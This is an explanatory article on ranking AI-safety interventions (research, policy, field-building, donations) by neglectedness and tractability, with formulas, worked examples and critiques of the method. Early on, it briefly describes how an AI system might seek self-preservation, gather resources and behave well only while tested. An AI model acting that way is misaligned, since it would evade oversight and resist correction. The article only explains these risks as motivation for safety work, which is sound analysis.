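# Which interventions most improve the outcomes of AI development? Ranking them by neglectedness and tractability

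## What counts as improving the outcome of AI, and who can do it?

Improving the outcome of artificial intelligence (AI) means making the technology, as it grows more capable, more likely to leave people and other beings better off and less likely to lead to catastrophe. This work includes laboratory research on how AI systems behave, campaigns for laws, courses that train new researchers, and donations to any of these. Nobody can do all of it, so individuals and funders have to choose. Many choose by asking how little attention an option already gets (its neglectedness) and how much progress extra effort would produce (its tractability).

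As of December 2026, the most advanced AI systems write software, solve open problems in mathematics, help with research and work coherently for long stretches. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, judges that such abilities make recursive self-improvement plausible, in which each AI system designs a better successor. AI companies have started to pursue this, and many of the people involved are asking whether anyone should. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's fast progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

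### The outcomes at stake

The list of outcomes that people worry about has grown. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years its main article on AI dealt mostly with systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) widened the list, and most discussions now cover five kinds of outcome.

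AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains that developers can train systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, but cannot directly specify the motive behind it. A system with almost any long-term goal can reach it more easily by staying switched on and gathering resources, and one that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until the test ends. Humans might go extinct as a result, or survive but lose control of the world.

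Catastrophic misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI's skills to cause catastrophic harm. For instance, AI could help someone without expert training build a biological weapon. AI doesn't need to match humans in every area to pose this danger. Qureshi (2026) points out in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a system that is only very good at biotechnology could be enough.

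AI that works exactly as its owners intend can still lead to extreme concentration of power. A dictator today depends on the loyalty of many soldiers and officials, but one person might be able to control an army of machines. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI speeds up research enough, a company or country six months ahead of its rivals could gain the equivalent of a six-year lead. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that concentration of power was among the concerns raised most often in interviews with 25 leading researchers. Preventing an AI takeover would not prevent this outcome and might make it easier, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant.

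The outcome of AI also includes how beings other than humans are treated. Some AI systems may come to have experiences, and no theory of consciousness is good enough to rule this out. 80,000 Hours expects people to treat such digital minds as tools by default, but also warns that digital minds with full rights might soon dominate the world through their numbers. AI could also help animals by making meat substitutes much cheaper, or harm them by making factory farming worse.

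Finally, humanity could survive without anyone seizing power and still end up with a much worse future than it might have had, because poor values or institutions became permanent. 80,000 Hours counts such a "lock-in of a worse future" as an existential risk, alongside extinction. It also describes a related danger called gradual disempowerment, in which states and firms hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, until human interests carry little weight. This could happen even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

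A person's values partly determine which of these outcomes belong on their list. Someone who doubts that a machine could ever matter morally will leave out digital minds. But 80,000 Hours thinks takeover and misuse would plausibly stay near the top even for people who care only about humans alive today, provided that transformative AI arrives soon.

### How far experts disagree about the risks

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, respondents were asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher than the median because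 a minority gave very high numbers.

Some later estimates from inside the industry are much higher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives one in its headline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. By contrast, Qureshi notes that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has called extinction worries "preposterous".

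These figures aren't directly comparable because they concern different events over different periods, and some are conditional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and that a change of wording can shift the answers substantially. Some definitions of "catastrophe" include outcomes far less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changes, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

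Sceptics dispute the mechanism as well as the number. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread through the economy no faster than firms, laws and habits can change. On their view, people could then stay in control without drastic policies, which might themselves do damage. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were calling AI transformative and taking recursive self-improvement seriously. They still expect institutions to set the pace, and they want resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, to become central to its defences. A reader they persuade will want different interventions from one who shares Irving's estimate.

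### How an intervention reaches an outcome

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated ordinary users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Qureshi argues that neither group has strong enough reasons to act unprompted, because companies face commercial pressure to move fast and politicians face elections. So an outsider who wants to change the outcome mostly has to change what a developer or a government does, and the main kinds of intervention are different ways of doing this.

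Technical safety research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend (alignment), limit the damage if they do not (control), and understand how they work internally (interpretability). Suppose a researcher finds a way to tell when a model is lying. A company that builds the test into its monitoring could catch a dangerous system before release and prevent a takeover, but the test only helps if the company uses it. 80,000 Hours observes that research can matter even when it fails, because if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, more work will reveal that sooner and strengthen the case for a pause.

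Policy researchers work out which rules and institutions would help, such as a duty on companies to disclose how their most capable models behave, or a way to switch off large data centres in an emergency. Their proposals have no effect until someone with authority adopts them, so advocates and lobbyists try to persuade legislators, voters or company boards. Together, policy research and advocacy can affect outcomes that technical work doesn't address. For example, a rule about whom a powerful AI system may obey can directly affect the concentration of power.

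A campaign's effect can depend heavily on whom it tries to persuade. 80,000 Hours gives an example from animal welfare. The number of vegetarians and vegans has stayed roughly flat over twenty years of animal advocacy, while a campaign aimed at companies persuaded hundreds of them to switch to cage-free eggs. That campaign cost about $85 million over ten years, and 80,000 Hours estimates that it has already spared around a billion chickens life in a cage.

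Field-building means recruiting, training and organising people to do any of this work. It affects outcomes less directly than the work itself because it depends on other people's careers. Neel Nanda, for example, was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced Nanda to safety researchers and helped to find internships. Nanda joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads its mechanistic interpretability team. This example shows how field-building can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because 80,000 Hours chose the example and hopes to take some of the credit, and Nanda might have found the field anyway.

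People who work inside AI companies or governments have the most direct influence on decisions. A civil servant can write rules that an outsider can only propose. A company employee can argue about how to divide computer chips between safety research and making models more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks the race between companies makes it very tempting to cut corners in this trade-off. But employers limit their staff's influence, and work that makes a company's products safer may also help it build more powerful ones.

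Donations pay for other people's work, so they affect AI outcomes through the same path as that work. Some people choose a well-paid career mainly so they can donate, which 80,000 Hours calls earning to give.

### The next dollar or worker

An individual can choose how to use their working time, money and attention, including what to study, whom to talk to and which politician to write to. A funder controls far more money and helps determine which organisations exist, but can't spend that money well without capable people to hire. Neither controls how fast AI advances or how others respond. Both have to take the work already under way as given, so the question for them is how much one more dollar or year of work would add.

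That quantity is the marginal value. If V(R) is the good that a total amount of resources R achieves, the average value of a unit is V(R)/R, while the marginal value of the next unit is V(R + 1) − V(R). The two can differ greatly. Suppose twenty volunteers at a food bank pack 1,000 parcels, an average of 50 each. A twenty-first joins, but the tables are crowded and the total rises only to 1,010, so that volunteer's marginal value is 10 parcels.

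Even this may overstate the difference the volunteer makes. If the food bank keeps a waiting list, and the next person on it packs just as fast, the total would have been 1,010 anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the volunteer, and impact is the difference between that and what did happen. Here the volunteer's impact at the food bank is zero, though the person still on the waiting list is free to help somewhere else. But the next volunteer can also add more than the average. If 300 finished parcels sit in the storeroom because nobody can drive, someone with a van adds 300.

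The same reasoning applies to AI. A researcher who takes a job at a popular safety team displaces the next-best applicant, and so contributes only the difference in how well the two would do the job, plus whatever the other applicant does instead. A donor who fills a gap that a large foundation would have filled has in effect given the foundation that money. 80,000 Hours applies the idea to the world's effort as a whole, asking which problems fall furthest short of the resources they would get in an ideal allocation. As more people join a neglected area, the best opportunities are taken, and the organisation accepts that its list of problems would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

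### Ranking problems and ranking interventions

Much of the literature on doing good compares problems such as AI, pandemics and factory farming. 80,000 Hours estimates that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than a hundredfold. But someone who has chosen AI still has to decide whether to fund a laboratory or a lobbyist, and AI's rank among problems doesn't help them work out which is better.

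If a takeover is half as likely as a donor had thought, every option that would cut the risk by a given fraction loses half its value, but the order among those options stays the same. People will rank the options differently if they disagree about which outcome is most likely, or about whether developers and governments will act on what others give them.

Interventions on the same problem can differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar, as examples from medicine show. 80,000 Hours describes a comparison of health treatments by how much ill health each prevents per dollar, as measured in randomised trials. Drugs for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer related to AIDS, are expensive and bring a small benefit. Spending the same money on antiviral therapy prevents more than ten times as much ill health, and preventing the transmission of HIV during pregnancy costs about a quarter as much as antiviral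 therapy for the same benefit. A rich country would pay for all three, though their cost-effectiveness differs roughly fortyfold. Across the whole sample, the best interventions prevented about 60 times as much ill health per dollar as the median. The original analysis contained mistakes that overstated the top result, but the leading treatments kept their places after correction.

Nobody has run trials of this kind on ways to prevent an AI takeover, and the results would come too late to use. 80,000 Hours concedes that progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise than progress on global health, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do. AI interventions may well vary in effectiveness as much as medical ones do, but finding the best ones means relying on indirect signs, chiefly how crowded each kind of work is and how much extra work on it seems likely to achieve.

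## How do neglectedness and tractability produce a ranking?

At first, funders had only a checklist for judging opportunities by how crowded a field was and how likely progress seemed. It came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that wanted to tell large donors which fields, or "causes", to enter. In *Strategic cause selection*, Karnofsky (2012) observed that most big foundations choose their causes "from the heart" and ask critical questions only afterwards. Karnofsky guessed that this first choice explains most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do. On this checklist, a promising cause had a wide gap between the world as it is and as it could be, few people able to close that gap by paying or voting for change, and few other strong funders. But if the strong funders already in a cause kept getting excellent results, that was a reason to join them.

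By May 2013, GiveWell was asking of every cause what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it (GiveWell, 2013). It looked for causes that received unusually little philanthropy relative to their importance and tractability. 80,000 Hours borrowed these factors that December in *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013). "Tractable" then meant that there were definite interventions backed by strong evidence, such as trials or a track record. 80,000 Hours advised against starting with numbers because there was hardly any data on what extra resources achieve in different causes, and a hasty model could lead people to neglect whatever was hard to quantify.

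A checklist doesn't help much when one option is better on one factor and worse on another. Karnofsky's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* (2014) compared causes in American politics. Criminal justice reform stood out as tractable, because the political right had begun to join the left in wanting fewer people in prison. Labour migration stood out as important, because moving to a richer country can multiply a person's income several times over. Zoning reform stood out as neglected, because almost nobody was working on it. Karnofsky used judgement to rank zoning below the other two, as the method had no rule for how neglected a cause must be to make up for being less important.

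Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute provided such an exchange rate in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), deriving a formula for the value of extra research that turned out to have the same three factors. 80,000 Hours published its own numerical version, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, in April 2016. In 2017 it defined tractability, which it calls solvability and had previously scored loosely, as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Meanwhile, GiveWell's project for large donors had become Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

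### The identity

With that definition the three factors multiply together to give the quantity a donor wants, the good done by one more dollar:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The fractions on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Suppose a problem receives $20 million a year, so $200,000 is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, and solving 1% of it saves 1,000 lives, then $200,000 saves 100 lives, at $2,000 each.

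The same thing in calculus, with V for value, S for the share solved and R for resources, is

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (R × dS/dR) × (1/R).

In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt called this step mathematically trivial, since it only inserts terms that cancel. The step is useful in practice because it's very hard to estimate directly what a dollar does for, say, nuclear safety, but people can look up how much the world spends on it and argue separately about the stakes.

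The identity is true of any problem, so it can't show by itself that neglected problems are better. If spending on a problem rises tenfold, the neglectedness term falls to a tenth of what it was. But if every dollar achieves as much as the last, the tractability term rises tenfold at the same time, and an extra dollar does as much good as before. So neglectedness matters only if returns diminish. A tenth of the spending means ten times the good per dollar only if each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. This pattern is called logarithmic returns, and most of the case for ranking problems with this method depends on it.

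### Scores that add up

The raw numbers vary enormously. By 80,000 Hours' figures the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000. So the organisation converts each factor into a score on which two extra points mean ten times as much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a user can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. The main columns of the rubric are these:

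| Score | Importance: cut in extinction risk if solved | Importance: healthy years of life saved each year if solved | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
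| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

The two importance columns reflect a value judgement about how many years of healthy life are worth a given cut in extinction risk. 80,000 Hours describes these trade-offs as extremely uncertain. They matter less for someone choosing between two ways to prevent the same AI catastrophe, because both are scored in the same column.

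80,000 Hours counts spending towards neglectedness only if it deliberately targets the problem. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research, which the neglectedness score leaves out. The solvability score is supposed to make up for this, because doubling the deliberate effort will solve less where other people have already tried the promising approaches. 80,000 Hours also assumes that any problem already gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It scores gambles by their expected result, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving 10% of it.

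A problem's total score can be converted back into an estimate of impact. For example, a problem that scores 10 for importance, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability has a total of 20. Solving it would save 10 million years of healthy life annually. A neglectedness score of 6 corresponds to 1,000 full-time staff or $100 million. Doubling the staff would solve 1% of the problem, saving 100,000 healthy years annually, or 100 for each new staff member. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure for a total of 20, but prefers to use the scores only to compare problems.

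Even those comparisons are coarse. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, though three points is a factor of about 30. In the 2016 scores, AI risk ranks more than a thousand times above health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site. Some pairs of problems come out 10,000 times apart, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real differences are so large. A very high score may just be the result of an unnoticed mistake.

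### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns starts from our ignorance of how hard some problems are. We know roughly what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a precise description of human values. The model gives each such problem a difficulty, D, and assumes that the problem remains entirely unsolved until total resources reach D, at which point it is completely solved.

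If we don't know even D's order of magnitude, a natural starting point is to treat every order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely. Suppose that D lies between $1 million and $1 billion. That range spans three orders of magnitude, so D has a one-in-three chance of lying between $1 million and $10 million, and the same chance of lying between $100 million and $1 billion. Covering the first of these ranges takes $9 million and covering the second takes $900 million, for the same chance of success.

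In general, if the range runs from x to y, the chance that resources R are enough is

P(R) = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x).

If a solution is worth B, the expected benefit is B × P(R), which is a constant multiple of log R plus another constant. Doubling R always adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance of success, wherever one starts. In the example that is 10 percentage points. The derivative gives the marginal value:

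marginal value = B / (R × ln(y/x)).

Only R, the amount already spent, changes as the project spends more, so the marginal value is proportional to 1/R. Another million dollars adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success after the project has spent $10 million, but about 0.14 points after it has spent $100 million.

These are the odds before anyone has started. A team that has spent R without success has learned that D is bigger than R, which raises the marginal value somewhat, to B / (R × ln(y/R)). Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution as the prior, which has a long tail of very hard cases, and again the marginal chance of success was a constant divided by R. So the result doesn't depend much on the exact prior, as long as we don't know how difficult the problem is. If a project includes a large task of known cost, spending less than that cost achieves nothing, and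 the curve near the start isn't logarithmic.

For research, the value of success also has to allow for the fact that somebody would probably have found the answer later. An extra dollar now mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of that dollar as

p × B / (R × ln(y/z)),

where B is now the benefit per year, R is annual spending, z is everything spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. The three factors are all here: B for importance, 1/R for neglectedness, and p / ln(y/z) for tractability. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposed annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar.

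Now suppose that fusion is ten times harder, so that the chance of success reaches 50% only after 1,000 times the spending to date. The estimate falls by only a third, to about $14.50, because the formula uses the logarithm of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, provided that a solution is possible and might turn out to be easy. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero, so the estimate stays low whatever the other values are.

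AI safety consists of many questions, so the argument has to work for whole fields too. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems range over several orders of magnitude in difficulty, with about as many problems in each, and in which harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. If people solve the easy ones first, each further order of magnitude takes ten times as much effort and yields about the same benefit. A simple simulation modelled researchers who can't tell which problems are easy and so split their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns predict a factor of 2. With 200 problems, which span a much wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

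The evidence from real fields is suggestive but varied. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rises steadily while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, which is consistent with firms learning in proportion to what they make and their improvements multiplying one another. Quality of life also rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. None of these cases is a political campaign, and measures such as "first-rate discoveries" are open to dispute.

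One study Cotton-Barratt mentions is more relevant to a young field like AI safety. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. If progress in a new field grows with the square root of resources, a field with a tenth of the money makes only about three times as much progress per extra dollar, rather than the ten times a logarithmic relationship would imply.

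Diminishing returns are better established than the exact shape of the curve. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa. Expanding it in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, but large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns most plausible but accepts that returns might diminish somewhat faster or slower. It also accepts that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue.

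The same guide raises the question of whether to count only current spending or everything ever spent on a problem. Malaria nets last about two years, so current spending is the relevant figure. Researchers need to invent a vaccine only once, so everything ever spent on the search counts. Much alignment research is like the vaccine, while monitoring a company's new models is closer to the nets, because someone has to repeat it for each release.

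### How much tractability can vary

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, turned these ideas into a rule of thumb that doubling the resources for nearly any problem worth considering would solve an expected 1% to 100% of it. The baseline is a problem for which a doubling solves an expected 10%. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get that far. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are easier than this. For example, with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy rarely stay neglected.

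The argument holds only if returns are at least roughly logarithmic. Kwa's counterexample is a heap of rubbish in a back garden. Each lorry-load costs about as much to remove as the last, so it makes no difference how much other people have already paid. A reply to the post offers the Covid-19 vaccine as another counterexample. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay to distribute doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal.

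The problem must also be solvable, and somebody must know where to start. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no "attack" on them. The core of the alignment problem may not meet this condition. Another reply cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, as saying that it saw no promising angle of attack on that core problem. If it is right, the problem falls outside the hundredfold range, however few people work on it.

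The narrow range may also come partly from how people define problems. A further reply suggests that we tend to describe a problem so that most of it remains unsolved but a serious effort could still make noticeable progress. We don't usually think of world hunger as 90% solved, though fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Narrowing a problem to its unsolved part raises tractability and lowers importance by the same factor, so the good done per dollar doesn't change. A tractability score therefore means little without the importance score it was paired with.

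80,000 Hours' rubric lets tractability, which it calls solvability, vary by a factor of 10,000 and neglectedness by a factor of a million. If Kwa is right that tractability varies by a factor of only 100, neglectedness strongly affects the ranking, because no plausible difference in tractability can make up for a thousandfold difference in spending. The estimate of spending is also usually easier to check than the estimates of scale and tractability.

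Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a similar shift in practice, but for another reason. The funder now gives somewhat less weight to tractability than it did early on because it found tractability hard to predict. The campaign for more house-building in American cities looked nearly hopeless when the funder made its early grants, but has since won major laws in New York and California. However, the weight has moved mostly to importance. Coefficient Giving thinks the first dollars into a truly neglected field go especially far, but it will also enter a crowded field if the stakes are high enough.

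### A worked comparison

Spending on two AI interventions often differs by much less than a factor of a thousand, and tractability can then matter as much as neglectedness. In an invented example, a scheme to audit AI companies receives $5 million a year and a research programme receives $200 million. Completing either would reduce the risk of catastrophe by the same amount, so importance doesn't affect their ranking. Doubling the audit budget would achieve 1% of the scheme's goal, while doubling the research budget would achieve 5% of the programme's. If returns are logarithmic, raising a budget from R to R + $1 million amounts to log₂((R + $1 million)/R) doublings.

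| | Audit scheme | Research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending per year | $5 million | $200 million |
| Share solved per doubling | 1% | 5% |
| Doublings bought by an extra $1 million | log₂(6/5) = 0.263 | log₂(201/200) = 0.0072 |
| Share solved by an extra $1 million | 0.26% | 0.036% |

The extra million does about seven times as much good in the audit scheme. The scheme is 40 times as neglected and a fifth as tractable, so its first extra dollar does 40/5 = 8 times as much good. Averaged over the full million, the advantage is a little smaller because a million is a large addition to the organisation's existing five million, and returns diminish noticeably as it is spent.

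Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, how much the world should spend on something altogether, from marginal priority, where the next dollar should go. Research has the higher absolute priority here, although the next dollar should go to the audit scheme. The scheme's advantage shrinks as its budget grows, and disappears at $40 million, a fifth of the research budget. From then on, a donor should split new money between auditing and research one to five, in proportion to their tractability.

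An error would not have to be very large to reverse the ranking. Research would rank above auditing if doubling its budget solved more than about 37% of its problem instead of 5%, which is optimistic but well inside Kwa's range. It would also rank higher if doubling the audit budget solved less than about 0.14% of the auditing problem, which would make auditing exceptionally intractable. On 80,000 Hours' scale, auditing scores about 8.6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, and research scores about 5.4 for each. Leaving out importance, the totals are 12.6 and 10.8, a difference of less than two points, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

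## When does this method mislead about particular interventions?

The three factors come from comparisons between whole problems, so they can mislead in new ways when used to choose between interventions on AI.

### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

A problem can be crowded while some of its solutions get almost no money. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) gives the example of nuclear war. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that on limiting the damage afterwards. Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, so the organisation ALLFED studies foods that people could produce without the sun. A donor who looked only at total spending on nuclear war would pass over this work. The essay therefore suggests asking how much money goes to each solution.

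Suppose, with invented figures, that work on nuclear war receives $300 million, of which $3 million goes to food research. Food research is then 100 times as neglected as the whole problem. But it can't stop a war or save anyone from the blasts. If complete success in food research would avert a fifth of the expected harm, it is a fifth as important as the whole problem. With equal tractability, its advantage is then 20-fold rather than 100-fold.

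People often forget this correction. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), whose title abbreviates the three factors and "back-of-the-envelope calculations", gives the example of attempts to improve decisions in major institutions. People estimate importance by imagining much saner governments, then count only the few workers who describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making". This leaves out everyone else who already helps governments decide well, so the field looks more neglected than it is. The essay recommends defining the problem by the work whose budget is being counted, then asking how much that work could achieve on its own. According to the essay, for instance, probably no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. Combining the field's small budget with the full value of avoiding that catastrophe would therefore overstate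 the case for funding it.

Kwa's rule of thumb, that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, can make the error larger. The same essay imagines a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Someone redefines the plan to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, where staff can hardly reach them. Importance rises about a thousandfold. Hardly anyone works in the war zone, so neglectedness barely changes, and under the rule of thumb tractability falls by only a factor of 100. The plan looks ten times better, although the next dollar would vaccinate the same people as before. "Preparing for an intelligence explosion", meaning a very rapid burst of AI progress, can be overrated in the same way if its definition of success includes an ideal division of the resources of outer space.

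It is also harder to find out how much is spent on a solution than on a problem. The 2023 essay calls rainforest protection a neglected solution to climate change that only a few organisations work on. A reader replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. Another reply points out that the best solutions change over the years, while a problem can last for a whole career. So a student deciding what to learn may do better to think about problems, even if a donor deciding where to give this year should think about solutions.

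### Two factors that are hard to separate

Gil points out in a short forum post that importance depends mostly on the problem, so interventions against the same AI catastrophe are similarly important but differ in tractability and neglectedness. Gil adds that a donor who keeps finding neglected and tractable interventions for a supposedly crowded problem should stop assuming that others have taken the best ones.

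A ranking within AI rests mainly on tractability and neglectedness, which are difficult to estimate separately. Judging tractability means estimating how much more of a problem would be solved if its resources doubled. This is harder for a project with two employees than for a field of a thousand, because it's hard to say what percentage of the problem two more people would solve. Someone who rates the small project as highly tractable may be assuming that plenty of easy work remains because so few people have tried, which counts its neglectedness twice.

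*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* proposes merging the two factors. Tractability becomes the share of the problem that one extra dollar solves, which gives

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS/dR).

As before, V is value, S is the share solved and R is total spending. R is no longer a separate factor. It only determines where an intervention is on its curve, and so which value of dS/dR applies. In the earlier comparison between an audit scheme and a research programme, dS/dR is about 0.29% of the goal per million dollars for auditing and 0.036% for research. Since the two goals are equally important, a donor can choose between them using these two figures alone.

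The essay's conclusion that low spending can never make up for lower tractability is also mistaken. At any given level of spending, the audit scheme solves less per dollar than the research programme, but it still ranks higher because far less has been spent on it.

A merged estimate is harder for other people to check because it gives only a guess at the share of AI risk that a million dollars removes. Merging works best when the donor has a particular project in mind and can describe what the money would buy.

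### Is the calculation circular?

A donor who knows all three factors already knows what the next dollar achieves. Without that knowledge, the scores are just opinions expressed as numbers. Some critics conclude that the framework is muddled, because it is meant to help when cost-effectiveness is too hard to estimate, yet tractability, as 80,000 Hours defines it, already requires an estimate of what extra resources would do. They would rather estimate the effect of the money directly.

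*Against neglectedness* takes this objection further, arguing that because "% increase in resources" cancels out, any quantity could replace it, even the number of "dragons in Westeros". The percentage also depends on how much other people have already given. A $100 gift to a charity that has received $100,000 is an increase of 0.1%, while a $200 gift to one that has received $1 million is an increase of only 0.02%, though the gift is twice as large. If nobody has spent anything yet, the percentage is infinite and the calculation fails.

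The method is still useful despite these points. A café owner who estimates the day's takings by multiplying customers per day by spending per customer is also using a term that cancels, and will probably get a better figure than by guessing the takings directly. Dragons would not work as the cancelling term because nobody knows how much good a dragon does. Division by zero is a problem only when a donation is large compared with what others have given, and then the donor can ask what the whole sum would achieve.

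The essay is more persuasive about how people use the method. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of $8 billion a year as one of the major arguments against working on it. An entrepreneur wouldn't stay out of a market just because others had invested heavily in it. A big problem may absorb billions before returns fall much. Building a sound system of global governance, for example, takes far more work than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. The essay also argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so how well a person fits a job can matter more than how crowded the field is. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already allows personal fit to change the result by up to a hundredfold.

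Direct estimates avoid some of these difficulties, but they also involve guesswork. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns against multiplying long chains of guesses, because the errors multiply too. If each of five inputs is double its true value, the result is 32 times too high, and general optimism about AI policy could easily inflate all five. The essay calls the worst cases "conclusion-laundering", where the result is merely the author's opinion in the form of a number.

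### When the first dollars achieve nothing

Ranking by neglectedness relies on the 1/R rule that follows from logarithmic returns, but some efforts achieve nothing until they reach a certain size.

Suppose a campaign for an AI law needs $20 million to win a majority of legislators, and the law fails with anything less. The campaign has $1 million. A programme that monitors AI systems has $50 million and would do as much good as the law if completed. Someone assumes logarithmic returns for both and guesses that each doubling of funding achieves 5% of either goal. This happens to be right for the monitoring programme.

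| Where $5 million goes | Doublings | Predicted share of goal | True share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, from $1 million to $6 million | 2.58 | 12.9% | 0% |
| Campaign, from $15 million to $20 million | 0.42 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Monitoring, from $50 million to $55 million | 0.14 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The rule rates the campaign's first $5 million 19 times as highly as monitoring, even though that money achieves nothing unless someone supplies the other $14 million. The rule then undervalues the last $5 million, which gets the law passed, by a factor of nearly 50.

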